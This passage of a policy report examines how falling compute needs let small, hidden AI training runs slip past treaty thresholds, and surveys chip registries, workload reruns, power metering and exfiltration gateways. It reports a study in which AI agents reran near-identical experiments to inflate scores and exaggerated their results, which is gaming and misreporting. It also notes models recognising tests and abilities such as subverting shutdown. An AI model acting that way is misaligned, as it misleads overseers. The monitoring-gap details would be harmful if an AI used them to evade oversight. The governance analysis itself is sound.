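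As frontier runs keep growing, the developer falls about five more months behind each year at g = 10, and about seven at g = 3. Under these assumptions, a run below a fixed threshold never produces a model as good as the best models of its time.

The growth of frontier training runs may slow. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training times, and says that if training times stop lengthening, growth could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster. Spending shows little sign of slowing so far. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute spending is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, although those totals include the cost of running models for customers. If frontier runs stopped growing while methods kept improving for everyone, the delay would settle at the times in the table.

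Published forecasts tend to be about how large training runs will become. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether anyone will use 10^27 FLOP for a training run before June 2027. Epoch AI projects how many notable models will exceed various compute thresholds up to 2030. It warns that for thresholds far below the frontier, such as 10^23 FLOP, the number of published models could easily be four times its projection, so small runs are hard to count even when nobody is hiding them.

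### A sudden breakthrough

The formula assumes steady progress, but a new learning method could cut the compute needed all at once. Suppose someone finds a method that needs a thousandth of the data (k = 1,000). That is far more than any of the controlled experiments achieved, but still a hundred times less than the gap in raw text between a frontier model and a young adult. The effect on training compute depends on how much more computation the method uses per example (r):

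| Compute per example (r) | Fall in training compute | Compute to match Grok 4 | H100s needed for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1,000-fold | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 40 |
| 30 times higher | 33-fold | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1,200 |
| 1,000 times higher | None | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 40,000 |

If compute per example stays the same, the breakthrough would cut training compute a thousandfold, which equals three years of progress at tenfold a year, or more than six at threefold. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 to prevent the same training. A single H100 can perform 10^22 FLOP in under ten months, and inspectors could not realistically look for individual chips.

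A 30-fold rise in compute per example is closer to the saving of about 20-fold in total compute that the human comparison suggested. A run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would still be slightly above the EU threshold, but a facility with 1,200 H100s is too small for satellites to identify reliably.

If compute per example rises a thousandfold, the first run needs a large facility, so inspectors have a good chance of finding it. That might not last, because engineers often greatly reduce the compute a new method needs once it works, as they did with Dreamer 4. If they cut compute per example threefold each year, the thousandfold increase would shrink to thirtyfold in a little over three years. Governments that learned of the discovery would then have some warning.

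### How a treaty would change the rate

A treaty that stopped frontier training would probably also slow the fall in compute needs, because developers would have no stronger models to distill from. They also couldn't run the large experiments that show which methods work at scale.

This hardly matters for an ability that published models already have, because a violator can download one of those models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers of open models have often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. A cap on training can therefore prevent only abilities that no available model has, and a violator pursuing those has no teacher model to learn from.

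Suppose the frontier is at 5 × 10^27 FLOP when the treaty starts, and the ability the parties fear would take ten times as much compute. At g = 10, a hidden project could reach it with 10^24 FLOP after 4.7 years. If the treaty reduced g to 3, the project would need almost ten years, and at 1.6 it would need 23. So a treaty could gain more time by slowing research than by setting a lower cap, since at g = 3, lowering the cap tenfold gains only about two years.

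Secrecy at frontier companies could also slow a hidden project. The measured rates of catch-up come from a period when many methods spread between developers. Fogelson and colleagues note that these companies may keep new methods, data and hardware improvements to themselves, which could substantially slow progress for everyone else. A government that steals those methods or has its own strong researchers would be less affected.

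### Automated research

AI systems could speed up efficiency gains by doing some of the research themselves. They already write code, run experiments and tune training settings, but it is unclear whether they can find new learning methods on their own.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested this by asking AI agents to invent a post-training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had not seen the paper describing that method and had no internet access. Each received 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and a strong existing method to improve on.

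Fable 5 made no real improvement. On a generous count, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. At equal training time, and counting only changes within the rules, it achieved 15 per cent. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that chance would improve their scores, and they exaggerated in their reports how new and useful their methods were. Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training did better but still didn't match the human method, so the models seem to have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

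This was a single task, and Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast. The amount of compute also matters to inspectors, because 3,000 GPU-hours would be about 4 × 10^21 FLOP if the GPUs were H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed. That is less than half the total at which Scher's treaty would start monitoring a training run. A search for a better method can consist of many experiments of this size.

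AI can speed up research without doing all of it. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, drew on internal data and interviews at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a combined index of test scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but that the speed-up was only 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers.

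METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious obstacle to more of it over the next year. But outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR found most informative before publication.

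Doubling the speed at which methods improve would square g and halve all the times in the table. METR's result could imply an even larger change, because it covers progress from all sources. Suppose that compute used to grow fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, which together are equivalent to a 15-fold annual increase in compute. Indices of this kind rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, so doubling their pace would take a 225-fold increase a year. If actual compute still grew fivefold, efficiency would have to improve 45-fold a year. With the lower speed-up of 1.4, it would have to improve about ninefold. The time to 10^24 FLOP would fall from 5.7 years to 1.6 years with the 45-fold improvement and 2.8 years with the ninefold improvement.

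These figures are very speculative. METR measured how fast one company's best models were improving, not how fast the compute needed for older abilities was falling, and a hidden project would benefit only if it obtained the company's methods. Still, compute efficiency may be one of the easier research goals to automate. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay based on two case studies, notes that agents now make progress on tasks where success is easy to check. It is easy to check whether a technique lets a small model reach a fixed loss with less compute, though confirming that it also works at the frontier is much harder because it takes a large run.

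Researchers disagree about how far the acceleration will go. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. A July report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute also gives reasons why progress could slow.

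FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives about a 31 per cent chance that Google DeepMind will report by the end of 2027 that it has reached its own warning threshold for automated AI research. This forecast is only indirect evidence about how quickly compute needs will fall, because it also depends on how DeepMind tests its models and what it chooses to report.

### Whether the largest developers give warning

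More efficient training also helps the organisations that already have the most compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more people reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which lets everyone reach a higher level with the same budget. The paper measures efficiency per dollar, which includes gains from cheaper chips as well as better methods. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

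The distinction comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied it to learning from less data. A method that learns more from each example helps a small laboratory with little data, but also helps a large company get more out of a huge dataset.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest developers will usually reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones. Suppose an ability needs 10^28 FLOP today and the requirement falls tenfold a year. A company that can use 10^27 FLOP reaches it after one year, a smaller company with 10^25 after three, and a research group with 10^24 after four. In the two years before the smaller company catches up, governments could tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, for example, or have software companies use the larger company's model to find and repair security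 flaws. If the leaders increase their compute in the meantime, they reach the ability sooner and the delay grows.

This is a reason to watch the largest developers even if inspectors can't find every small run. But the warning may fail for several reasons. A developer may not notice a dangerous ability until many people are using the model. The developer may also publish the model's parameters, or a spy may steal them, and either would end the delay immediately. Some dangerous tools may never need a large run. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took only about 10^20 FLOP to train.

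The argument also assumes that efficiency gains reach the largest developers. If a small group had a secret method 1,000 times more efficient than ordinary methods, its run of 10^24 FLOP would match an ordinary run of 10^27 FLOP. The group could overtake companies with hundreds of times more chips and produce a model with capabilities nobody had seen before.

A treaty cap also weakens the warning, because large developers that obey it stop finding out what models above it can do. The first to reach a dangerous ability may then be whoever breaks the treaty. Pilz and colleagues accept that a pause works best while few organisations could build the dangerous models. During a long pause, the access effect steadily increases that number, and they doubt that even global coordination and strict oversight of compute could fully control the spread.

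### Whether small models catch up with large ones

The largest developers may lose much of their advantage even if they keep spending more. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare two developers who both start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. One spends the same amount every year, and the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6. Both benefit as chips improve 1.4-fold and training methods 2.8-fold a year. Their scaling law gives the loss of the best model for a given amount of compute:

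L = 1.7 + 1070/C^0.155

Here C is effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra FLOP. Both developers' losses approach the same floor of 1.7. The richer developer's loss gets near the floor sooner, and can then fall only slightly further.

In this model, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. It falls to 0.09 after ten years, although the richer developer is then spending more than 300,000 times as much, and to 0.01 after 20 years. The timing depends heavily on the scaling law. With an older law, in which loss falls more slowly as compute grows, the gap takes about ten years to peak.

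Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large advantage a "governance window", in which regulators can concentrate on a few developers. They argue that after this window closes, limits on total compute may not stop frontier abilities from spreading widely. In their model, however, both developers benefit from cheaper chips. A cap on FLOP would remove that benefit, so the smaller developer would have to rely on better methods, although cheaper and more efficient chips would still make its training run easier to hide.

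The evidence from real models is mixed. On a knowledge test, Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the best models at any price. But these cheap models may have been expensive to train. When they compared models by size, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. They are also unsure whether the argument applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, since models trained that way can learn skills beyond predicting human text.

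In their July 2026 follow-up, Fogelson and colleagues show that whether the gap closes depends on how we measure ability. It eventually closes on any measure with a maximum, such as the share of questions answered correctly, but on many measures without a maximum it never closes.

For example, suppose a large model makes a mistake on one step in 10,000 and a small one on one step in 1,000. On a ten-step task, they succeed 99.9 and 99.0 per cent of the time. But the large model can take on a task of about 6,900 steps before its chance of success drops to half, compared with about 690 steps for the small one. If both models become ten times more reliable, the difference in success rate on the ten-step task nearly disappears, while the difference in task length grows from about 6,200 steps to 62,000.

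The usefulness of compute thresholds then depends on whether a danger appears at some fixed level of ability. Guiding a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon might be one such danger, because once a model can do it reliably, a better model adds less risk. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that if the restricted developer's methods or chips keep improving, compute controls only delay this kind of ability.

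In computer security, the defender's lead over the attacker matters as well as what the attacker can do. Defenders with the largest models might stay ahead as long as those models keep improving. A lead may help defenders less in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

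## Checking chips and workloads when training runs are small

When a forbidden training run fits into a building that satellites can't pick out, inspectors can still follow each chip from the factory to its data centre and check whether known chips are doing the work their owner has declared. Counting chips works the same way whether a run uses 80 chips or 80,000. Workload checks can also catch small runs, but inspectors then need many more samples and can tolerate far less unexplained activity.

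### Following chips from the factory

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres, partly because better distributed training methods will let many sites work as a single data centre.

Inspectors start counting chips at the factories. An advanced AI chip consists of a processor and high-bandwidth memory, joined in a step called packaging. Because only a handful of firms supply the chipmaking machines, processors and memory, inspectors can compare one firm's records with another's. If the memory makers have shipped enough memory for a million chips and the packaging plants report only 900,000, inspectors can ask the firms to explain the difference.

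The manufacturer enters each chip in a registry with its serial number and first buyer, and every later owner reports moving, selling or scrapping it. Inspectors visit the declared data centres, match the chips in the racks to the registry and install cameras so that no chips are removed unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could begin immediately if governments granted access. Export controls make this easier by concentrating the chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part.

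Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was. Owners would avoid the visits and reveal only their chips' approximate location. But each chip would have to prove its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's answers. The method therefore probably needs more secure chips than today's.

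None of these steps depends on how much computation a training run takes. The parties could lower a cap from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP and keep the same registry, inspectors and cameras, but the registry would have to be more complete. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in a year takes 80,000 H100s, or 0.4 per cent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, while reaching 10^24 in the same time takes 80, or four in every million. I doubt that any inventory of 20 million objects could be that accurate, although 80 missing chips matter only if one project holds them all.

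### Chips the registry misses

The largest gap is chips sold before the registry starts. Owners can declare them and inspectors can check the declarations, but some will stay missing. If a million H100-equivalents remained unaccounted for, as the ownership data discussed earlier suggest, they could complete about 12 runs of 10^27 FLOP in a year, or 12,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP.

This gap should shrink as old chips fail, but falling compute requirements make each remaining chip more useful. If the compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold each year, the share of that training an old chip can do grows tenfold each year for as long as the chip runs. Starting to track chips early is therefore valuable even if no treaty is in sight. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US Commerce Department's export-control office track sales of American chips, which would preserve some of the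 records that a later registry would need.

Consumer hardware is the other gap. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that a treaty can leave phones and laptops alone, because AI chips are a distinct product costing around $40,000 each. Someone could try to combine hundreds of ordinary chips instead, but communication delays and limited memory would make each chip far less useful than its rated speed suggests.

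That argument is strong for today's frontier runs but weaker for small ones, because much of the penalty comes from making many chips work together. If Byrnes were right that one gaming card could train a human-level AI, no registry of specialised chips would help. Authorities could widen the definition of a regulated device. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that computing resources can be measured by memory and by the connections between devices, as well as by operations per second. A definition that used all three could cover a large cluster of gaming cards without covering someone who owns a single card. At still lower thresholds, it would have to cover single cards too, and the registry would grow from millions of chips in data centres to a far larger number in homes and offices.

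### Rerunning a sample of the work

Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to know what the chips have computed. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save copies of a model's parameters at intervals during training, together with the data and code used in between. An inspector picks an interval at random, repeats the training from the copy saved at its start, and checks that the result matches the copy saved at its end.

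To prevent the developer from rewriting the records later, the inspector receives a hash of each record when it is made. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The hash doesn't reveal what the file contains, so the developer can keep the file private until an inspector selects it. The rerun then requires a facility whose computers both sides trust to give the right answer and not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

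The number of checks follows from a simple formula, which Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply to records of data-centre traffic. If a share p of the records is false, the probability that k random checks will catch at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1 per cent of records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one, however many records there are.

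A site with 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. A run of 10^27 FLOP, roughly the scale of today's frontier runs, would use 79 per cent of that. A run of 10^24 FLOP would use 0.08 per cent, or about seven hours of the site's time. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of catching each run, assuming that every record covers the same amount of computation and that a rerun always exposes a false record.

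| Chips monitored | Share used by a 10^27 FLOP run | Checks needed | Share used by a 10^24 FLOP run | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | Cannot finish in a year | None | 8% | 37 |
| 100,000 H100s | 79% | 2 | 0.08% | 3,800 |
| 20 million H100s, about the world total | 0.4% | 760 | 0.0004% | 760,000 |

A run a thousand times smaller therefore needs roughly a thousand times as many checks, or about two thousand times as many at the single large site. Dividing the chips among several sites makes little difference to the total. A hundred sites with 1,000 H100s each would need 3,700 checks in total, almost the same as one site with 100,000.

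The extra reruns are manageable. If each record covers 1,000 chips for an hour, 3,800 checks would repeat less than half a per cent of the large site's yearly work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft describing a complete inspection system, allows for automated screening of millions of workloads a day, so 760,000 checks a year is a reasonable number.

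False alarms are a more serious problem. Suppose one honest record in 10,000 fails to match because of a hardware fault or a software error. Inspectors would see such a failure about once in 13 years if they made 760 checks a year, but 76 times a year if they made 760,000, and any of these could look like a treaty violation. If they treat every mismatch as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse, but they can't accept every excuse either, because the checks would then deter nobody. The draft therefore calls for an agreed procedure that reveals progressively more about a suspicious record until both sides can tell whether the mismatch was an error or a deliberate violation.

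### Accounting for all the chips' time

Rerunning recorded work can't reveal work that nobody recorded, so inspectors also have to show that the declared work accounts for nearly all of the chips' time, leaving too little for a forbidden run. At the site with 100,000 H100s, they could rule out a run of 10^27 FLOP even if half of the year's computation were unexplained. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, they would have to explain all but 0.08 per cent. Audits of companies' own compute disclosures are much less precise, with an error of about 6 per cent at best, according to *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026).

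*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, describes three kinds of monitoring hardware that could help. The first is security features inside the chip, which can restrict it to approved software and log what it runs. These could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but each country would have to trust chips that a rival may have designed or made, and owners might have to replace insecure chips. The second is a network tap, a separate device that copies the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. The third is a sensor outside the chip, such as a power meter. Taps and sensors have the advantage that inspectors could add them to existing data centres.

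Every operation takes energy, so power use gives some indication of total computation, but the same meter reading can correspond to very different amounts of work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that the energy per operation on Nvidia A100 chips varied 25-fold, mainly with the number format but also with the values the chip was multiplying.

The result is the largest amount of hidden computation that meter readings could not rule out, divided by the machine's capacity in the declared number format. In the worst case, this ratio was 1.16. It can exceed 1 because the chip runs faster in some formats than in others. The 1.16 figure is a cautious upper limit, but a test schedule designed to defeat the meter still hid at least 0.41. The limit fell to 0.059 when inspectors could also rerun the declared work under known operating conditions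 and other restrictions applied.

If that best figure also held for H100s, a site with 100,000 of them could hide up to 1.9 × 10^26 operations a year. The meter would help rule out a run of 10^27 FLOP at that site, but the hidden total could be nearly 200 times the size of a 10^24 FLOP run. Power metering is therefore useful mainly for catching large violations. Kimpson and colleagues also assumed that the meter was perfect and that the declared work had actually run, and inspectors would have to confirm the second assumption separately.

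Limits on communication between chips have a similar problem. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Connections within a group would be fast, while those to the outside would be fast enough to send text to users but too slow for ordinary large-scale training. A group of 128 H100s would need more than 600 years to perform 10^27 FLOP but only about seven months for 10^24. The limit would not prevent the smaller run, because one group could do all of it internally. Inspectors would have to use smaller groups, which may be too small to run large models efficiently, or combine the limit with other checks.

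Baker and colleagues designed their system to cover the use of thousands of chips for several months, not such small runs. 2,000 H100s running for two months already perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Baker and colleagues also propose staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. These need no new technology but, like whistleblower programmes, work less well when few people know about a run.

### Limiting the information that leaves a data centre

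Inspectors could also try to make a hidden run useless by keeping its results inside the building. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes sending all of a site's traffic through a checkpoint that records hashes of it. The inspector later selects an output at random, and the operator has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted it well. The part that the computation can't predict sets a limit on how much secret information could have left, so text that a permitted model would have written almost identically could hide very little.

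The operator could demonstrate this inside an enclosure that the inspector controls, or the inspector could do the calculation inside one that the operator controls. A third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly but does not reveal the data or the model.

Cankaya and colleagues describe a gateway that could do the recording. It would standardise the traffic's timing and technical labels so that they could not carry hidden messages. Optical splitters would let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so neither would have to trust a processor made by the other.

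By one estimate, about 0.1 bits of unexplained information could remain in each token a model produces. At a site with 200,000 chips working at full capacity, this could total 40 megabits a second, enough to send a one-terabyte model out in under three days. The estimate is a worst case, in which the operator controls every output. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from tiny rounding differences between runs, and software that always calculates in the same order can remove nearly all of them. DeepSeek has released such software for one of its large models.

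Small training runs weaken a limit on outgoing information less than they weaken the other checks, because a model's size grows more slowly than the compute used to train it. By the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^27 FLOP produces a model with about 2.9 trillion parameters, and a run of 10^24 produces one with about 91 billion. The second model is 32 times smaller, so the permitted leakage rate would have to be 32 times lower to delay its removal for as long. If a new learner needed less data because it used a much larger network, as Gwern proposes, its model would be even harder to remove. Transferring the 200 terabytes of the brain-sized network discussed earlier would take more than a year at 40 megabits a second.

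This check does not stop the training. A forbidden model could still be used inside the building, and a short but valuable answer takes very little data. The check also depends on guards and sensors to ensure the site has no other connection to the outside. For these reasons, Cankaya and colleagues treat the gateway as one part of a system that also has to account for the chips' time.

### Costs and lawful users

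Sampling costs depend mostly on the total number of chips, but the cost of guarding them depends on the number of sites. The draft system overview sets a target of keeping verification below 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent. At $40,000 a chip, 100,000 H100s cost $4 billion, so a 1 per cent budget would be $40 million. For 100 H100s, it would be $40,000. That would hardly pay for one guard, but the same draft requires continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, its cables and everyone who enters.

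Lower thresholds would also subject many more sites to checks. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates imply that extending checks from data centres above 10 megawatts to those above 0.1 megawatts would raise the number of sites from roughly a thousand to tens of thousands. Many of the additional owners would be universities, hospitals and small companies that don't intend to train a dangerous model and have no staff to deal with inspectors.

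Governments could avoid guarding so many sites by moving the chips into a few large facilities, as Scher's treaty proposes. Lawful users would then rent time there instead of owning machines. They could probably continue most of their work, but they would depend on the facility's operator and have to trust it to protect their data. Baker and colleagues limit their system to large-scale computing, partly to reduce the risk that governments misuse it to gather information or concentrate power. A threshold low enough to catch small runs would remove that safeguard.

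Another option is to ban training at monitored sites and allow only inference, which means running finished models. Any training would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to add up FLOPs or decide which small runs belonged together. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against relying mainly on this approach. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is arguably harder, but it would allow some training. An inference-only rule would also stop lawful users from training models, such as a hospital that wants to use a monitored cluster to train a small model to read scans.

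### How far the prototypes have come

None of the technical systems is ready for a treaty. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a non-expert's survey published on 1 December (David (in Somerville), 2026), concludes that a pause on training agreed today would probably require shutting down data centres and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

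Some of the components needed for these checks exist. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that developers, including Amodo, are working on pilot systems meant to prove that a set of chips is used only for inference, or that training follows agreed code and data. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested zero-knowledge proofs on language models with up to 70 billion parameters. The operator first commits to the values passing between all parts of the model, and then has to prove only a random selection of the calculations, plus those that handle the input and output. This reduces the computation needed for the proofs, but the method checks the outputs of a declared model and can't show that the chips did nothing else.

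Other components are still designs. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their gateway in software but have not built it. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single connection at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second. They expect faster hardware to close that gap and think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The proposal to bound unexplained information includes only a rough plan for a prototype.

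Estimates of how long a working system would take range from under two years to about five. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They expected most other methods to need years of research. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort.

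The runs that inspectors need to catch will keep shrinking in the meantime. Even at the traditional estimate of a threefold drop each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 240-fold in five years. A monitoring system designed around today's largest runs could therefore be out of date before it is installed.

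## Rules that do not depend on training compute

Legislators could keep compute thresholds and adjust them as training requires less compute. They could also base rules on something else, such as a company's size, a model's abilities, or the research that makes training more efficient. How much they need these alternatives depends on what a compute threshold is for, and experts disagree about that.

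### Is compute a good enough filter?

Heim and Koessler defend the threshold as a first filter. A company planning a run above it has to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results help decide which safeguards the model needs. Compute suits this purpose because a company can estimate it before training. Heim and Koessler accept that compute tracks risk only roughly, and suggest combining it with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most widely used.

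Hooker (2024) concludes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the present thresholds are likely to fail. Small models now often outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, easily beats Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Hooker attributes such gains to better data and training methods. She adds that no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

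The comparison with Falcon is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small model may have trained on far more text, which narrows the gap in compute. Heim and Koessler also reply that Hooker overlooks the threshold's purpose as a filter, which doesn't have to measure risk precisely. Their reply is a good answer to false alarms, which lead to some testing and paperwork for a company, but a poor one to missed models, because nobody looks more closely at a model that the filter lets through.

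As training takes less compute, rules based on training compute miss more models. Longer reasoning at run time has the same effect because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it can greatly change a model's risk with no extra training.

### Adjusting the threshold

Better training methods are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but regulators have reason to raise it if models just above it turn out to be harmless or if many small developers start to exceed it. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the 10^26 FLOP threshold is meant to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. That makes sense for a reporting rule, but a treaty cap has to fall as training methods improve, because it is meant to keep a fixed level of ability out of reach.

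Hooker proposes a threshold set each year at a percentile of the models released, using an index of several measures instead of compute alone. If developers release 200 models in a year and the rule covers the top 5 per cent, regulators examine ten, however much compute those ten used. This keeps the regulator's workload manageable. But the rule can't enforce a cap, because the top 5 per cent become more capable every year and a secret model would not be counted.

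The parties could agree in advance on a schedule for lowering a compute cap, but the right rate is hard to choose. Suppose they lower a cap of 10^25 FLOP threefold a year, while the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls tenfold a year. After three years the cap is 37 times too high. If they instead lower it tenfold a year and the compute needed falls only threefold, the cap ends up 37 times too low and forbids a lot of harmless work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends letting regulators revise the threshold quickly and using capability tests to set it.

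Another approach is to count effective compute, which is the FLOP total multiplied by the efficiency of the developer's methods. If a company trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and its methods are five times as efficient as a public reference method, its effective compute is 2 × 10^26, above the California threshold. Heim and Koessler consider this a better indicator of risk than plain FLOP but much harder to measure.

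The multiplier is hard to establish in large part because only the company knows its methods, and it has an interest in reporting a low number. A regulator could ask it to train two small models, one with its own methods and one with the reference method, but some improvements show their full benefit only in large runs. The regulator could instead test the finished model and look up how much compute public models needed to get the same score. The company wouldn't have to reveal trade secrets, but this check is possible only after training, and it can't distinguish better methods from distillation or practice on the test. None of these adjustments helps find undeclared runs.

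### Rules based on company size

Thresholds determine which obligations each organisation must meet, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that they need not be based on compute. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, set a threshold of $100 million in training costs. A fixed cost threshold stops covering models of a given capability even sooner than a fixed compute threshold does, because better methods reduce the compute needed and cheaper chips reduce the price of that compute.

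A rule could instead cover every AI developer whose revenue or research spending exceeds a certain amount. California and New York already use revenue to decide which developers have heavier duties, and a legislature could drop the compute test. Financial auditors and tax authorities routinely check such figures. A company would not escape the rule by training more efficiently.

A small secret project would easily escape a spending rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that rate, the 80 H100s needed to reach 10^24 FLOP in a year cost about $2.5 million, which many ordinary businesses could afford. A spending rule also only identifies which companies to inspect, so inspectors still need a way to find out what those companies have trained.

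### Rules based on what a model can do

A bill before the US Congress would ban AI systems based on their abilities. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach human level. A new federal agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and supervise their removal. Development of advanced AI would stop until the agency had rules in place. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, as Stan reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death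 penalty.

Critics object to the bill's breadth. Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and might accept a temporary pause, but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

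A ban that defines prohibited models by their abilities would cover a learner as data-efficient as a child, however little compute it used. But inspectors can test only a finished model, and by then it may be too late. Peter Barnett of MIRI argues in *The Closing Window* that nobody can prove to a rival that every copy of a model has been deleted, since even the largest open models are only about a terabyte and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines.

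Tests can also miss abilities. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that evaluators can't yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Tests also won't cover secret models, because their developers won't submit them.

Scher suggests another use for such tests. Under a treaty that limits both compute and research, the models of known developers should stop improving. If a company's new model is better than its permitted compute and methods can explain, inspectors have a reason to investigate. They could then detect a gain in sample efficiency from the test results, even if the training run was too small to attract attention.

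### Audited disclosure of how companies use their chips

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, published the proposal.

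In the procedure Dean and Larsen describe, a company logs every job with its chip-hours and chip type, and for research jobs also the person responsible, the code and the data. Staff and AI classifiers then separate work that makes models more capable from work that doesn't. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an auditor checks them. The company also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as adding no capability, so that outsiders can judge whether it labelled them honestly. In their example, a company spends 66 per cent of its compute on improving capabilities, and an agreement to slow down would reduce that to 20 per cent.

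Lifland argues that slowing research achieves more than delaying large training runs. If companies only postpone the runs, better methods accumulate unused. Progress may jump when the runs resume, or someone may steal the methods in the meantime. A limit on research compute slows the discovery of those methods, including any that would let dangerous training fit into a small building. The limit would still need regular tightening, because if methods improve threefold, 20 per cent of a company's chips can do training that used to need 60 per cent.

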